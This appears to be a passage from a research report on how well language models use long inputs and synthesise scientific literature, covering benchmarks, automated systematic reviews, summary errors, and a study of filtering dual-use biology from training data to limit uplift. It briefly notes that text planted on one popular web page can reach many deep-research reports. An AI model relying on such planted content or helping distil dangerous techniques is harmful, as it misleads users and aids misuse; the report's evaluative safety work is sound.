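| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 81.5% | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 91.5% | 73.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 100.0% | 96.3% |

The improvement is large and recent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 brings one million token context window to Anthropic's flagship* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 18.5% at a million tokens. OpenAI reports the best score its models reached at any reasoning effort, so ordinary users may get somewhat worse results. The software developer Simon Willison thinks OpenAI may have overcome one of the long-standing problems with long inputs, which looks right for finding information in them.

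This doesn't mean every current model can do it. Claude Opus 4.7 scored far below its predecessor on this test while improving on software engineering. Cheaper models can also score much lower than expensive ones. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) reports 41.3% for a budget model called Luna and 91.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

MRCR scores are also weak evidence of how well a model handles the harder tasks. GraphWalks is a better test of these. It gives the model a list of connections in a network, and the model must find the points that are a given number of steps from a starting point, which requires following many chains at once. Anthropic included both tests in the system card (the technical and safety report) for Claude Opus 4.6. The two long-context rows in OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra are both MRCR, so the strongest result in the table above has no accompanying result on a task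 that requires combining information.

Independent researchers have filled some of the gap at shorter lengths. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) keeps the input at 128,000 tokens for its artificial tasks, and at up to 365,000 for others, while making the questions harder. The tests covered GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and several open models. Some did quite well on the easy settings, but every model's performance collapsed as the difficulty rose, which suggests that length is only one of the things that make a long input hard.

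OOLONG, by Bertsch and colleagues (2025), is the main test of counting and combining information across a long input. In its artificial half, the model must classify hundreds of small items and answer questions about the totals. GPT-5, then the best performer, got fewer than half the questions right at 128,000 tokens. A year later, *Trained Agentic Context Management* describes OOLONG as not yet saturated by frontier models.

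LongBench v2 tests understanding with 503 multiple-choice questions on real documents, conversations and code. Human experts with a 15-minute limit scored 54% when it came out in 2024. *Learning to Learn from Context* (AllSpark Team, 2026) reports 63.3% for Qwen3.5-397B and 62.2% for HY3-preview, both open models. It also reports results on a four-item version of MRCR, which tests how well models find items in long inputs. Qwen3.5-397B scored 67.8% and HY3-preview scored 33.0%. Although this compares only two models, a 35-point gap on MRCR alongside a one-point gap on LongBench v2 suggests that MRCR scores should not be used to measure comprehension.

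CL-bench comes closest to testing whether a model can produce something a person could act on. Its 1,899 tasks require a model to learn rules, facts or procedures from a supplied document and apply them, and an answer counts only if it meets every criterion on a checklist. The best model in the AllSpark team's comparison, Hy4-preview, solved 27.6%. Failed answers typically look plausible but turn out to have errors when checked in detail. The all-or-nothing marking understates how useful the answers are, since an expert could often repair one that misses a single criterion.

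### Tests built on scientific articles

SciTrek is the best test so far of reading many papers together. Li and colleagues collected 662 full-text articles in eight subjects, from economics to biology, and joined them into collections of four lengths. The shortest collections, at 64,000 tokens, average about four articles, and the longest, at a million, average 46. These articles are about 22,000 tokens each, so a million-token window holds about half as many as the round figure of 10,000 tokens per paper implies. The 2,121 questions concern titles, authors and references, such as how many articles have exactly two authors, or how many are cited by another article in the collection but cite none of the others. A program generates each question from a database query and runs the query to get the correct answer, which the model must match exactly.

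The researchers also gave the models the same information as short database tables, averaging about 2,000 tokens. That separates the reading from the arithmetic.

| System | Full text, 64,000 | 128,000 | 512,000 | 1 million | Tables, smallest collections | Tables, largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 61.0% | 46.5% | too long | too long | 95.2% | 72.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.7% | 26.0% | not run | not run | 91.7% | 31.5% |
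| GPT-4.1 | 21.1% | 11.7% | 3.9% | 2.5% | 69.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 5.4% | 2.8% | 1.3% | 1.1% | 28.6% | 4.0% |
| Extraction, then a database query | 38.4% | 35.3% | 34.1% | 25.6% | 90.6% | 87.5% |

Llama 4 Scout, which has an advertised context window of 10 million tokens, answered only about 5% of questions correctly on four papers. This is probably the clearest example of a model whose context window holds more text than it can use.

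There are three reasons not to read too much into the very low scores at a million tokens. First, the task gets larger as the collection grows. The average correct answer lengthens from about 6 words to 64, and o4-mini loses more than 20 points even when it reads from tables. Second, models that reason before answering scored 30 to 50 points higher than otherwise matched versions that don't, but no reasoning model took the test at 512,000 tokens or more. Third, the models date from 2025. Scores on MRCR at a million tokens have since risen from under 20% to 96%, and it would be surprising if scores on this test had not changed too.

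Li and colleagues examined 60 SciTrek questions that every model had failed at 128,000 tokens. Some models gave up and said the text held no answer, and some returned the wrong kind of answer, such as a list of names instead of numbers. All of them struggled with "not" and "never". Reasoning models tended to write a sensible plan and then invent the numbers it needed, especially counts of references. Scores hardly varied by subject, which is unsurprising because the questions were about titles and authors. For the same reason, SciTrek does not show whether a model understands what 46 papers claim.

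*SIN-Bench* (2026) tests understanding, but only of one paper at a time. Its inputs average 18,000 tokens, about 15,000 for text and the rest for figures, and its analysis of length covers texts of around 19,000 tokens and up. It therefore tests scientific reading but hardly tests the use of very long inputs. In 490 tasks, models find the evidence for a claim, judge whether given evidence is sufficient, answer questions and write a summary, citing figures and passages as they go. Claims without traceable evidence receive little credit. Gemini 3 Pro had the best overall score, 0.566 out of 1. GPT-5 gave the most accurate answers (0.767) but supported them less well, so some of its correct answers may have come from memory rather than from the paper.

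The most worrying result in SIN-Bench is that models usually failed to reject evidence that almost supported a claim. When a premise was missing or a condition didn't match, Gemini 3 Pro rejected the evidence 25% of the time, GPT-5 21% and a small Qwen model 4%. These rates are well below the 50% expected from random guessing, though the paper calls them close to chance. All three models rejected obviously wrong evidence every time. In the other tasks, Gemini either left out a necessary link in the evidence or gave many irrelevant citations. Requiring Gemini to state its evidence raised the accuracy of its answers slightly, from 0.694 to 0.726.

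*AcademicEval* (Zhang, Han and You, 2025) removes the title, abstract, introduction or related-work section from a recent paper and asks a model to write the missing part. The test updates itself with new papers so that models can't have trained on them. Inputs run from 8,000 to 72,000 tokens, and the longer ones add other complete papers as examples. The models tested, all now obsolete, had context windows of 8,000 or 32,000 tokens, so none was run on the longest inputs. On a measure of similarity to the original text, the best score was about 74 out of 100 for titles, 63 for abstracts, and 58.5 for related work, which draws on the abstracts of all the cited papers. Adding example papers seldom helped and often lowered the score a little, as if they were irrelevant text. When the models were given only the title, similarity for abstracts fell by about five points, so they had been using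 the rest of the paper.

### Loading everything, retrieving, or splitting the reading

AcademicEval compares, on a small scale, giving a model the whole text with giving it only retrieved passages. Llama-3 70B wrote abstracts either from the full paper or from 12 retrieved passages of about 500 tokens each. A second model, acting as judge, preferred Llama's abstract to the published one 55.5% of the time when Llama had the full paper and 43.2% when it had only the passages. An abstract has to summarize the whole paper, and a handful of similar-looking passages doesn't cover enough of it. For related-work sections, however, retrieval raised the win rate of a smaller model, Gemma, from 55.9% to 71.3%. The judge was a fairly weak language model and a lenient one, since it preferred machine text to published prose nine times out of ten for some systems on related work.

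A compromise is to retrieve documents and then compress them. In *BRIEF-PRO*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to reduce retrieved documents to the sentences needed to answer a question, which a larger model then answers. At 32-fold compression, the larger model answered chain questions 4.67% better on average than with an older method that compressed only 9-fold. The inputs were 5,000 to 15,000 words, about the length of one or two papers.

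Retrieval and compression both struggle with questions that draw on every document in a collection. Splitting the reading works better for these questions, and SciTrek reports a comparison that supports this but barely discusses it. In the last row of the table above, a 32-billion-parameter model first extracts titles, authors and references from the articles into tables, then writes a database query. Its window is about 128,000 tokens, so it can't have read the largest collections all at once. At 64,000 tokens it scores well below o4-mini, which reads everything at once. At a million tokens it scores 25.6%, ten times GPT-4.1's score with the whole collection loaded. Extraction errors cause most of its losses, since the same queries score 87.5% on correct tables. The method requires knowing in advance which details to extract.

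More flexible versions let the model decide how to divide the text. In *Recursive Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Kraska and Khattab keep the documents outside the window, in a programming environment. The model writes code to look at samples, search, cut the text into pieces and send each piece to a fresh copy of itself, then works from the copies' results. The paper reported that this method handled inputs about a hundred times larger than the model's window.

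*Trained Agentic Context Management* tests an extreme version of this approach, in which a fairly small open model is trained to divide a text among copies of itself that each see at most 8,000 tokens. The paper compares it on OOLONG with GPT-5.4, which received the full document in one call. The small model did worse on short documents but matched GPT-5.4 above 40,000 tokens. Splitting therefore hurts performance when the text fits comfortably in one call, and helps once reading it whole starts to fail. However, OOLONG's items are independent of one another, which makes them unusually easy to divide. Two papers that contradict each other may go to different copies, and neither copy would be able to detect the contradiction.

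OpenAI acknowledges that automatic summaries of a long session also lose details. In its programming tool Codex, GPT-6 Astra can instead keep running notes and search its earlier context for details the notes left out. OpenAI gives no separate score for this feature. Researchers have begun to test such arrangements in their own right, for instance in *LongHarness Bench* (2026). A harness is the software around a model that controls what it reads and when.

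With an 8,000-token limit, covering the reading list of 5 million tokens takes at least 625 separate readings. If each reading produces 500 tokens of notes, a copy of the model can merge 16 sets of notes at a time, so producing a single answer takes three more rounds. Each round adds a chance of losing a qualification such as "only at low temperature".

### Training models to combine information

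Ordinary text gives a model little practice at combining information from across a long input. Predicting the next word of a textbook mostly requires the last few pages, and few documents require tallying something across 60,000 tokens. Developers therefore create exercises to provide this practice. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues took long documents, picked out phrases that recur in them and collected snippets from around each one. An existing model then turned the snippets into exercises. Some require counting certain words, and others require writing a short piece, such as a dialogue or a quiz, that uses the scattered information about a phrase. No single passage is enough for either. Olmo 3's context window is only about 65,000 tokens, so the exercises train it to combine information across the length of perhaps half a dozen papers, based on the earlier estimate from its science PDFs.

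A model can also answer such practice questions from its memory of a famous document instead of using the text it is given. The AllSpark team tried to prevent this by rewriting 3,515 public documents, including legal filings, research papers and game manuals, with new names and altered numbers. They kept a question only if a strong model met at least 60% of the marking criteria with the document and no more than 30% without it. Training on the answers, followed by reinforcement learning, raised a 35-billion-parameter model's score from 13.7% to 24.6% on CL-bench and from 62.6 to 69.8 on AA-LCR, a separate test of reasoning over long documents. The model's recall of general facts fell slightly.

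SciTrek reports a similar result for a model with just 4 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning on questions about article collections raised the model's SciTrek score from 2.5% to 32.9% and its LongBench v2 score from 35.4% to 45.1%. Training it to give only the answers, with no reasoning, lowered its LongBench v2 score to 13.3%. Skill at combining documents seems to be fairly general, since practice on counting references carries over to other material, and small open models can acquire much of it.

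### How near the tests come to hundreds of papers

| Test | Material | Largest input |
|---|---|---|
| SIN-Bench | One paper with its figures | About 18,000 tokens on average |
| AcademicEval | One paper, abstracts of cited papers, a few example papers | 72,000 tokens |
| PredicateLongBench | Artificial tasks and adapted documents | 365,000 tokens |
| MRCR | Artificial conversations | 1 million tokens |
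| SciTrek | About 46 papers | 1 million tokens |
| BABILong | Short puzzles hidden in unrelated text | 10 million tokens |
| CorpusQA | Whole document collections | 10 million tokens |

Only the last two tests, BABILong and CorpusQA, are long enough to hold a reading list of 300 papers and five textbooks. BABILong reaches its length with filler. CorpusQA, a 2026 test that *Beyond Context Length* (2026) cites, is meant to test analysis of an entire collection, and its design is the closest to working through such a reading list. Among tests built from real scientific articles, SciTrek uses the most, 46, which is a realistic number for a narrow question once someone has chosen the right papers.

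None of these tests requires a model to turn dozens of conflicting papers into one working procedure, as distillation would. SciTrek covers many papers but not their scientific content, while SIN-Bench covers scientific content in a single paper. There is therefore strong evidence that the best models can find a stated fact in a million tokens, moderate evidence that they can count and combine information across 100,000 tokens, and little evidence on whether they can reconcile conflicting sources.

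The tests also don't measure how much work a model saves. To check SciTrek's answers, Li and colleagues paid people to answer 120 of the questions, but gave them the database tables because reading a million tokens of papers would have been impractical. There is therefore no score for people who read the articles, and no record of how long reading them would have taken.

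## Machine literature reviews compared with expert reviews

Medical researchers keep unusually good records of how long it takes to review a literature. A systematic review answers one question, such as whether a drug prevents a complication, by finding every relevant study under rules set in advance. Screening titles and abstracts alone can take weeks, and many reviews take over a year. Experts have already done these reviews by hand, so researchers can give a model the same task and compare its work with theirs. The subjects are harmless, but people in any science have to find, select, read and reconcile papers.

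### From a question to a cited answer

Two papers from 2024 each describe a system in enough detail to follow the process step by step. *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues, 2024) describes PaperQA2, built at FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory in San Francisco. *OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a system of the same name from the University of Washington, the Allen Institute for AI and several partners, including Meta.

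Both systems begin by searching. PaperQA2 turns the question into keywords and uses them to find candidate papers. OpenScholar compares the question's embedding with those of 234 million passages of 250 words each, drawn from 45 million open-access papers. It adds results from an academic search service and a web search engine.

The search can return a thousand passages, many of them useless. In OpenScholar, a second, small model reads each passage alongside the question and scores its relevance. The system gives some extra weight to highly cited papers, keeps at most three passages from any one paper, and passes the best ten to the model that writes the answer. PaperQA2 combines screening with extraction. A large model reads the 30 best passages, summarises what each contributes to the question and scores it. Accuracy fell significantly when the researchers removed this step, and fell even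 further when they kept it but used weaker models, such as GPT-3.5-Turbo.

PaperQA2 can then try other keywords, or look up the papers that a useful paper cites and those that cite it. A version with a fixed sequence of steps did worse. OpenScholar's model writes a draft and up to three criticisms of it, searches again if a criticism points to a gap, revises the draft, and checks that every claim that needs a citation has one. When the OpenScholar team used this process to make training data, the model that judged the results preferred the first draft to the revised one about 20% of the time.

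Neither system has a separate stage for reconciling papers that disagree, so the writing model has to do that from the passages it receives. In OpenScholar, the first ten passages total about 2,500 words, a third of an ordinary paper, so its results hardly depend on a long context window. They show how much a model can do with very little text when a separate process selects that text well.

### Questions that take an expert an hour

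To test PaperQA2, Skarlinski and colleagues wrote 248 multiple-choice questions about obscure findings in recent papers. Each answer was in the body of a paper but not in its abstract, and ideally nowhere else in the scientific literature. PaperQA2 used 14.5 papers per question on average. The people it was compared with had doctorates in biology or a related science, or were studying for one. They had about a week, could use any online tool and their institutions' journal subscriptions, and were paid $3 to $12 per question.

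PaperQA2 answered 66.0% of the questions correctly, about the same as the people, who answered 67.7% correctly. But PaperQA2 could decline to answer, and did so for 22% of the questions. Of the answers it gave, 85.2% were right, compared with 73.8% for the people. PaperQA2 was therefore wrong on about 12% of all the questions, and the people on about 24%. For a user who can't check the answers, this difference matters more than the similar share of correct answers. PaperQA2 cost $1 to $3 per question.

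The same team used PaperQA2 to write encyclopedia articles on human genes, which took an average of eight minutes and cost an average of $4.48 each. Specialists judged 375 statements from these articles and from Wikipedia's articles on the same genes, without knowing where each statement came from. The cited source did not support 13.5% of the machine's statements and 24.9% of Wikipedia's. This is a good result, but Wikipedia is a rather weak baseline because volunteers write its gene articles, which are not expert reviews.

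For a harder test of OpenScholar, doctoral students and more senior scientists wrote answers to 108 questions in computer science, physics and biomedicine. They could use search engines but no language models, and spent 56 minutes per question on average. Sixteen scientists then compared these answers with OpenScholar's. They preferred OpenScholar's answer to the human one 70% of the time when it used GPT-4o, and 51% when it used a much smaller model. They preferred answers from GPT-4o without retrieval only 32% of the time.

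Experts spent about 100 hours writing the 108 human answers. At the five cents per answer that Asai and colleagues report for the GPT-4o version, 108 machine answers would cost less than $6. The scientists liked the machine's answers mostly for their coverage and organisation, which an expert with about an hour per answer may well neglect. Their preference also doesn't show that the answers were correct. The team doesn't sell the system, and released its code, small model and collection of papers for free.

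### Hours saved in systematic reviews

The clearest figures on time come from two reviews of liver disease. Zou, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the screening gap but not the writing gap*, gave a model the inclusion rules for each review and asked it to screen the search results. One search had produced 1,077 records, duplicates included, and the other 464. Screening the larger set took about three hours and cost $82.50, and the smaller took two hours and cost $38.40. The researchers estimated that people would need 62 and 30 hours, which implies a time saving of around 95%. They didn't time anyone, but assumed that people would take just under four minutes a record.

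The model found 93% of the relevant studies in one review and 86% in the other. Very few studies were relevant, so the first figure could plausibly be anywhere from 66% to 100%. People still had to settle the doubtful cases and read the full papers to decide which to include. The team, which works at hospitals and universities, used OpenAI models on its institution's own platform.

A test on five other reviews found that older models reduced reviewers' workload by a similar amount. In *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials*, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash found at least 90% of the relevant studies from titles and abstracts and cut the workload by 62% to 97%. Qwen 2.5 cut the workload most but missed as many as 23% of the relevant studies.

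Cao makes much larger claims for otto-SR, a system that screens papers, extracts their data and judges their risk of bias. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, Cao's conference abstract from May 2026, claims that in two days otto-SR reproduced and updated 12 reviews by Cochrane, the best-known publisher of medical reviews. The abstract puts the equivalent human effort at about 12 work-years. That is one year per review, so the figure looks like the usual length of a review multiplied by 12 rather than a measured total. The system also started from finished reviews, whose authors had already decided what to ask and which studies would qualify.

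The accuracy figures are better evidence. According to the preprint, also called *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, otto-SR found 96.7% of the relevant studies among 32,357 citations, while graduate-level researchers found 81.7%. It extracted data with 93.1% accuracy, compared with 79.7% for people. In the Cochrane reviews, it found 114 eligible studies, while the original authors had 64. In the new analyses, the results of two reviews became statistically significant and those of a third stopped being significant. The preprint's abstract makes no claim about hours saved, but it mentions that two people reviewed every discrepancy, and any total should include their hours. UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR*, a page for medical librarians, describes the system as a company's unreleased product with a preview for people who sign up, so the developers probably have a commercial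 interest in these results.

A team from the drug company Merck, the health-data company IMO Health and the University of Rhode Island reported lower figures when testing its own platform. *Analysis of article screening and data extraction performance* reports an accuracy of 0.87 for screening full papers and 0.86 for extracting data.

| System or study | Material | People | System | Builder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
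| PaperQA2 | 14.5 papers per question | 73.8% of answers right | 85.2% right, $1 to $3 per question | Non-profit |
| OpenScholar with GPT-4o | Selected passages from 45 million papers | 56 minutes per answer | Preferred 70% of the time, about 5 cents each | Universities, a non-profit institute and Meta; free |
| Liver-disease reviews, screening | 1,077 and 464 records | 62 and 30 hours (estimated) | 3 and 2 hours | Hospital researchers, using OpenAI models |
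| otto-SR, screening | 32,357 citations | Found 81.7% of relevant studies | Found 96.7% | Company with a preview version |
| otto-SR, extraction | 495 studies | 79.7% accurate | 93.1% accurate | Company with a preview version |

Few studies measure how long people spend checking a model's work. Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*, did so in six ongoing reviews. In one group, a Claude model extracted the data and a person verified it, while in the other, people did both. Accuracy was 91% with the model and 89% without it, and the model saved a median of 41 minutes per study. This saving is much smaller than two days against 12 years, but it accounts for the time spent checking.

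Most of the other evidence on extraction is thin. *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction* reports that most earlier evaluations used one model, a small set of papers or a single run, and that several let models grade their own output. Tests of newer models still have such limits. In *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews*, Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on eight papers.

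### What goes wrong in the summaries

Models tend to state findings more broadly than the source does. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (2025), Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. A typical error is to change "the treatment helped these patients" to "the treatment helps patients", or to present a result as a recommendation. Three of the models, including GPT-4o, overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries by people. Asking the models for accuracy didn't solve the problem, and newer models tended to be worse than older ones. All ten are now out of date, so current rates may be much higher or lower.

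When models broaden a claim, they usually do it by dropping a condition, but they also leave out information without broadening anything. *What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?* (2025) tested several models on extracting data from clinical trials. What they extracted was mostly right, but they consistently missed key information. Customised prompts raised the share they found by up to 15%. Gu and colleagues point out that some earlier methods for shortening retrieved text could also discard crucial details to meet a length target.

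Zou and colleagues asked a model to draft whole reviews from the studies that screening had selected, producing ten drafts on each topic. The drafts had perfect titles and good introductions, but their results sections got sample sizes and effects wrong, left out important outcomes, and in several cases reported plausible findings that didn't exist. Extracting the tables and figures separately beforehand made no difference. The researchers did not try the leading public models, which might do better.

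Invented citations are mostly a problem for models that answer from memory. When the OpenScholar team asked GPT-4o for recent literature without retrieval, it made up citations in 78% to 90% of cases. A system that can cite only documents it has retrieved should rarely invent one, but a real paper may still fail to support the sentence that cites it. On questions that needed several papers, OpenScholar with GPT-4o scored between 38 and 52 out of 100 on a measure that combines how many statements have proper support with how many citations are relevant. OpenScholar's developers say its citations are about as accurate as those of human experts, but these scores suggest that neither is very accurate.

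A correct citation can also lead to an unreliable page. Zhang and colleagues put 176 questions to deep research agents and found that pages open to public contributions, such as Reddit threads and Wikipedia articles, made up 17% to 23% of the URLs that three open agents retrieved and 12.1% of the citations in Gemini Deep Research. The agents often retrieved the same few pages, and one retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a group about comparing products. An agent that runs dozens of searches can therefore rely on much narrower evidence than its list of sources suggests, and text planted on one popular page can reach many reports. Excluding pages open to public contributions made the reports worse. The questions covered topics such as finance, medicine and shopping, so agents may rely less on forums in specialised science, where forums have less useful material.

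Retracted papers can mislead a model too. In *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?* (2025), Mike Thelwall and colleagues asked a small OpenAI model to assess 217 papers that had been retracted or had similar problems. The model assessed each paper 30 times, and none of the 6,510 assessments mentioned the retractions or other problems. According to *Machines like us scientists?*, the search tool Scopus AI removes retracted papers from its collection, which can avoid this problem, but it works from abstracts and so can't critically assess the original data.

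Papers also contradict one another far more often than a summary may suggest. The FutureHouse team used PaperQA2 to extract about 35 claims from each of 93 biology papers and search for other papers that contradicted them. It flagged 2.34 contradicted claims per paper, and specialists who saw its reasoning agreed with 70% of those they checked. If that rate held, there would be about 1.64 contradicted claims per paper, or nearly 500 in a collection of 300 papers. Some of these contradictions arise because the papers used different conditions, and both are right about what they did. A model that misses the difference may combine parts of two separate methods.

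### Why a good summary can make bad instructions

Suppose a model summarizes 40 imaginary papers on fruit jelly. According to its summary, cooks have set pineapple with gelatine and with agar, the jellies firm up in a refrigerator in about four hours, and gelatine gives a softer texture. The summary is correct and would help someone decide what to make for a party.

Suppose the reader then asks for a recipe, and the model's instructions are to dissolve the gelatine in hot water, stir in the pineapple, and chill for four hours. The papers that used gelatine had used canned pineapple, but mentioned this only once, in a list of ingredients. Fresh pineapple contains an enzyme that breaks down gelatine, and the heat of canning destroys that enzyme. With fresh fruit, the jelly is still liquid the next morning. The summary also left out the word "canned", but the word wasn't necessary there.

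Merging methods also spoils the jelly. Agar has to boil before it will set, but boiling weakens gelatine. A recipe that combines the boiling step from the agar papers with the gelatine from the others sets poorly, even though it looks thorough.

A reader who wants to know roughly what a field has found loses little if one statement in ten is wrong, but a single wrong condition can make a set of instructions fail. Small error rates therefore compound. If a procedure has ten essential conditions and a model gets each one right 93.1% of the time, as otto-SR did in extracting data, the whole procedure is right 49% of the time. At the human extractors' 79.7%, that falls to 10%. This estimate is crude because extracting trial data isn't the same as writing a procedure, and many mistakes in a procedure don't make it fail. But the human figure suggests that specialists get procedures to work partly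 by noticing when a value can't be right, since they are unlikely to copy every value correctly.

### Whether an untrained reader would notice

A cook who doesn't know that an enzyme in raw pineapple stops gelatine from setting has no reason to question a model's recipe that omits the need to heat the fruit first. When the jelly fails, the cook will probably guess that it had too little gelatine, but adding more won't reliably fix it. The citations don't help much, because each step in the recipe, including stirring in the pineapple, is supported by a paper in which someone did it. An omitted condition is harder to detect than an invented reference, which readers can discover by searching for it, because there is no citation to check. Readers have to study the original methods closely to find the omission, and that is the work the model was supposed to save.

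Even specialists seem to find this sort of checking hard. In the contradiction study, some specialists judged claims using the same passages as PaperQA2, without seeing its reasoning. They agreed with one another about 76% of the time, but with the system only 60% of the time. Specialists who had seen its reasoning agreed with it 70% of the time, but they judged a different mixture of claims, so the difference may mean little. Still, Skarlinski and colleagues withheld the reasoning because they worried that it might sway the judges, and they suspect that the system was overconfident.

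Scientists, reviewers or other models judged these comparisons, so the results don't show how often a novice would catch an error. *Machines like us scientists?* is pessimistic about this. It reports that OpenAI's o3-mini set out a scientific debate elegantly and with reasonable judgment but invented a small part of the content, which is a problem for readers new to the topic.

### What carries over to dangerous subjects

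Little of the method depends on the subject, and Zou and colleagues expect it to work in other fields as long as an expert chooses the topic and validates the result. Fast, cheap searching and screening very probably carries over to any subject whose papers are in the same databases, except where a model refuses to help. Tests on liver disease don't measure such refusals.

The time savings carry over less well to someone who wants a working method. Systematic reviewers screen a thousand abstracts because missing a study could bias their result, but this person needs only a few good papers and can stop after finding them. In the earlier pendulum clock example, screening took 8 of the 258 hours of desk work, so cutting screening time by 95% shortens the job by only 3%. Reading and reconciling took 190 hours, and the evidence for savings on those tasks is weaker. Gartlehner and colleagues measured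 a saving in extraction, but for trained reviewers filling in a form. The liver-disease drafts went wrong when the model had to combine the studies.

Reviewers also know what question to ask and which studies would answer it, and they put this knowledge into the model's instructions. A novice would have to get this knowledge from the model too.

Medical trials are also easier to search for. Journals expect them to be reported in a standard way, databases index them, and several teams often study the same treatment. Writing on a dangerous technique may be sparse and decades old, and some of it may exist only as scans or behind a paywall, outside OpenScholar's open-access collection. Omissions matter more in that literature. A system that finds 93% of the relevant studies misses about one in 14, and leaving out one trial of 14 barely changes their average. If only three papers describe a step,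 the missed paper may be the only one that gives the condition that matters. If only one paper describes it, the model has no other account to compare it with.

Some of this literature is incomplete because authors or officials deliberately withheld details. Reading more papers can't recover details that were never published, so the system must either report the gap or guess. PaperQA2 did well on a simple version of this problem. Given 42 statements on which its builders knew of no research, it correctly reported a lack of evidence 98% of the time. But a paper with one detail removed is more like the near-miss cases in SIN-Bench, where everything fits except a single premise. Gemini 3 Pro rejected the evidence in only a quarter of those cases.

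## The same model with and without documents

The comparisons with expert reviews don't show how much of a model's answer came from the documents in front of it. A model that writes well about liver disease may have learned most of it in training. One way to find out is to ask the same model the same questions closed-book and open-book, and subtract:

gain from reading = open-book score − closed-book score.

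If a model answers 30% of a quiz about a lighthouse correctly from memory and 85% with the keeper's logbook, the logbook adds 55 percentage points. If the lighthouse is famous and the model already knows 80% of the answers, the logbook can add at most 20, however well the model reads.

On ordinary questions, GPT-4o did much better when OpenScholar supplied it with passages, but GPT-3.5-Turbo sometimes did worse with documents than without them when the passage it needed was in the middle of a long input. Testers can't remove what a commercial model already knows, so they have little room to measure a gain on widely discussed subjects.

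### Models that never saw the literature

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, avoided the problem of memory by training models without most of the relevant papers. The team was from EleutherAI, a group that builds and studies open models, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They trained several models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. Every model had 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned). One model was trained on ordinary text, and the others on the same text without the documents that a filter had flagged as related to dual-use biology. The models were otherwise identical, so any difference between them should come from the missing documents.

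The stricter filter dropped every document that contained at least two of 6,178 specialist terms. That removed about 35 million of the 410 million documents in the main stage of training, or 8.4%. The weaker filter worked the same way in the main stage, but in the final stage a small classifier checked the flagged documents and restored some of them.

To measure the knowledge stored in the models, the team used WMDP-Bio, a public test of 1,273 multiple-choice questions on background biology. The questions are harmless but stand in for more sensitive knowledge. Each has four options, so random guessing scores 25%.

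| Model | All questions | Questions that are harder to guess | Without seeing the options | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 43.2% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 34.7% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 33.9% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

The first column overstates the filtered models' knowledge. Always picking the longest option scores 46%, which is higher than either of their scores. The second column leaves out 405 questions that three other language models all answered correctly from the options alone. A model that can answer a share k of the questions and guesses the rest at random scores k + (1 − k)/4. By this estimate, the unfiltered model could answer about 24% of the remaining questions without guessing, and the filtered models 12% or 13%. When the models had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, the strongly filtered one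 did no better than chance. Filtering hardly changed the models' general knowledge.

The team then ran a second test to see whether the filtered models could still use the missing knowledge if they had it in front of them. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write one multiple-choice question about each of 1,000 abstracts from the collection of papers that had defined the filter's target. The models saw only the question in the closed-book version, while the open-book version added the abstract, which contained the answer.

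In the closed-book test, the filtered models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. They did nearly as well in the open-book test as the unfiltered model, which scored high. The paper charts these scores without giving exact percentages, but EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post on the same work, describes the closed-book scores as near random chance and the open-book scores as near the baseline. The low closed-book scores mean that these models couldn't guess many of the answers from the wording, so their open-book scores must come mostly from reading the documents.

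Filtering some 35 million documents out of the training text removed knowledge the model would have remembered, but left its ability to use a supplied passage almost intact. For any one question, giving the model a single paragraph made up for nearly all of what the filter had removed.

### How far one abstract is from 300 papers

The open-book test is much easier for a model than working with a real collection would be. Each question came with the one abstract that answered it, so the model did not have to find, select or reconcile sources. EleutherAI compares this setup to perfect retrieval, with no noisy, misleading or conflicting information.

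These models couldn't have taken a harder version anyway. The team trained them on sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 1,500 words. An abstract fits, but an ordinary paper of 10,000 tokens is about five times that length, and the reading list of 300 papers and five textbooks is more than 2,000 times that length. The models also had no training as chatbots, and they only picked answers from a list, which is a different task from writing a procedure that someone could follow.

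It isn't clear how hard the questions were. O'Brien and colleagues describe them as trivial for a non-expert who has the abstract, but their instructions to Claude asked for questions that need deep understanding and solid background knowledge even with the paper open. If Claude followed the instructions, the models did more than copy an answer out of a paragraph. Otherwise, the test is close to the planted-fact tests that the best models passed years ago.

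The filtered models' open-book scores stayed slightly below the unfiltered model's. EleutherAI suggests that a model does best when it can combine what it remembers with what it reads. The missing background made little difference when the filtered models had one clear abstract to read, but it might matter much more with dozens of papers that disagree, because a reader settles disagreements partly by knowing the field. In that case, filtering would protect better against distilling a whole literature than the open-book test suggests. This is a guess, and these models are too small and have too short a context window to test it.

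A larger model would probably use a passage better than these did. The unfiltered model was weak even for its size. It scored 53% on WMDP-Bio, while Llama 3.1 8B, an open model only slightly larger, scored 72% because Meta trained it on far more text. The open-book result is therefore best treated as a minimum for what a model can do with one relevant passage.

Few other teams could have run this comparison, because each model took about five days to train on 128 high-end processors and the project's training contract cost $476,000. To run the same experiment, a company that sells a frontier model would have to pay to train a second version of it, which would be many times larger than the models used here.

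### What filtering can and cannot prevent

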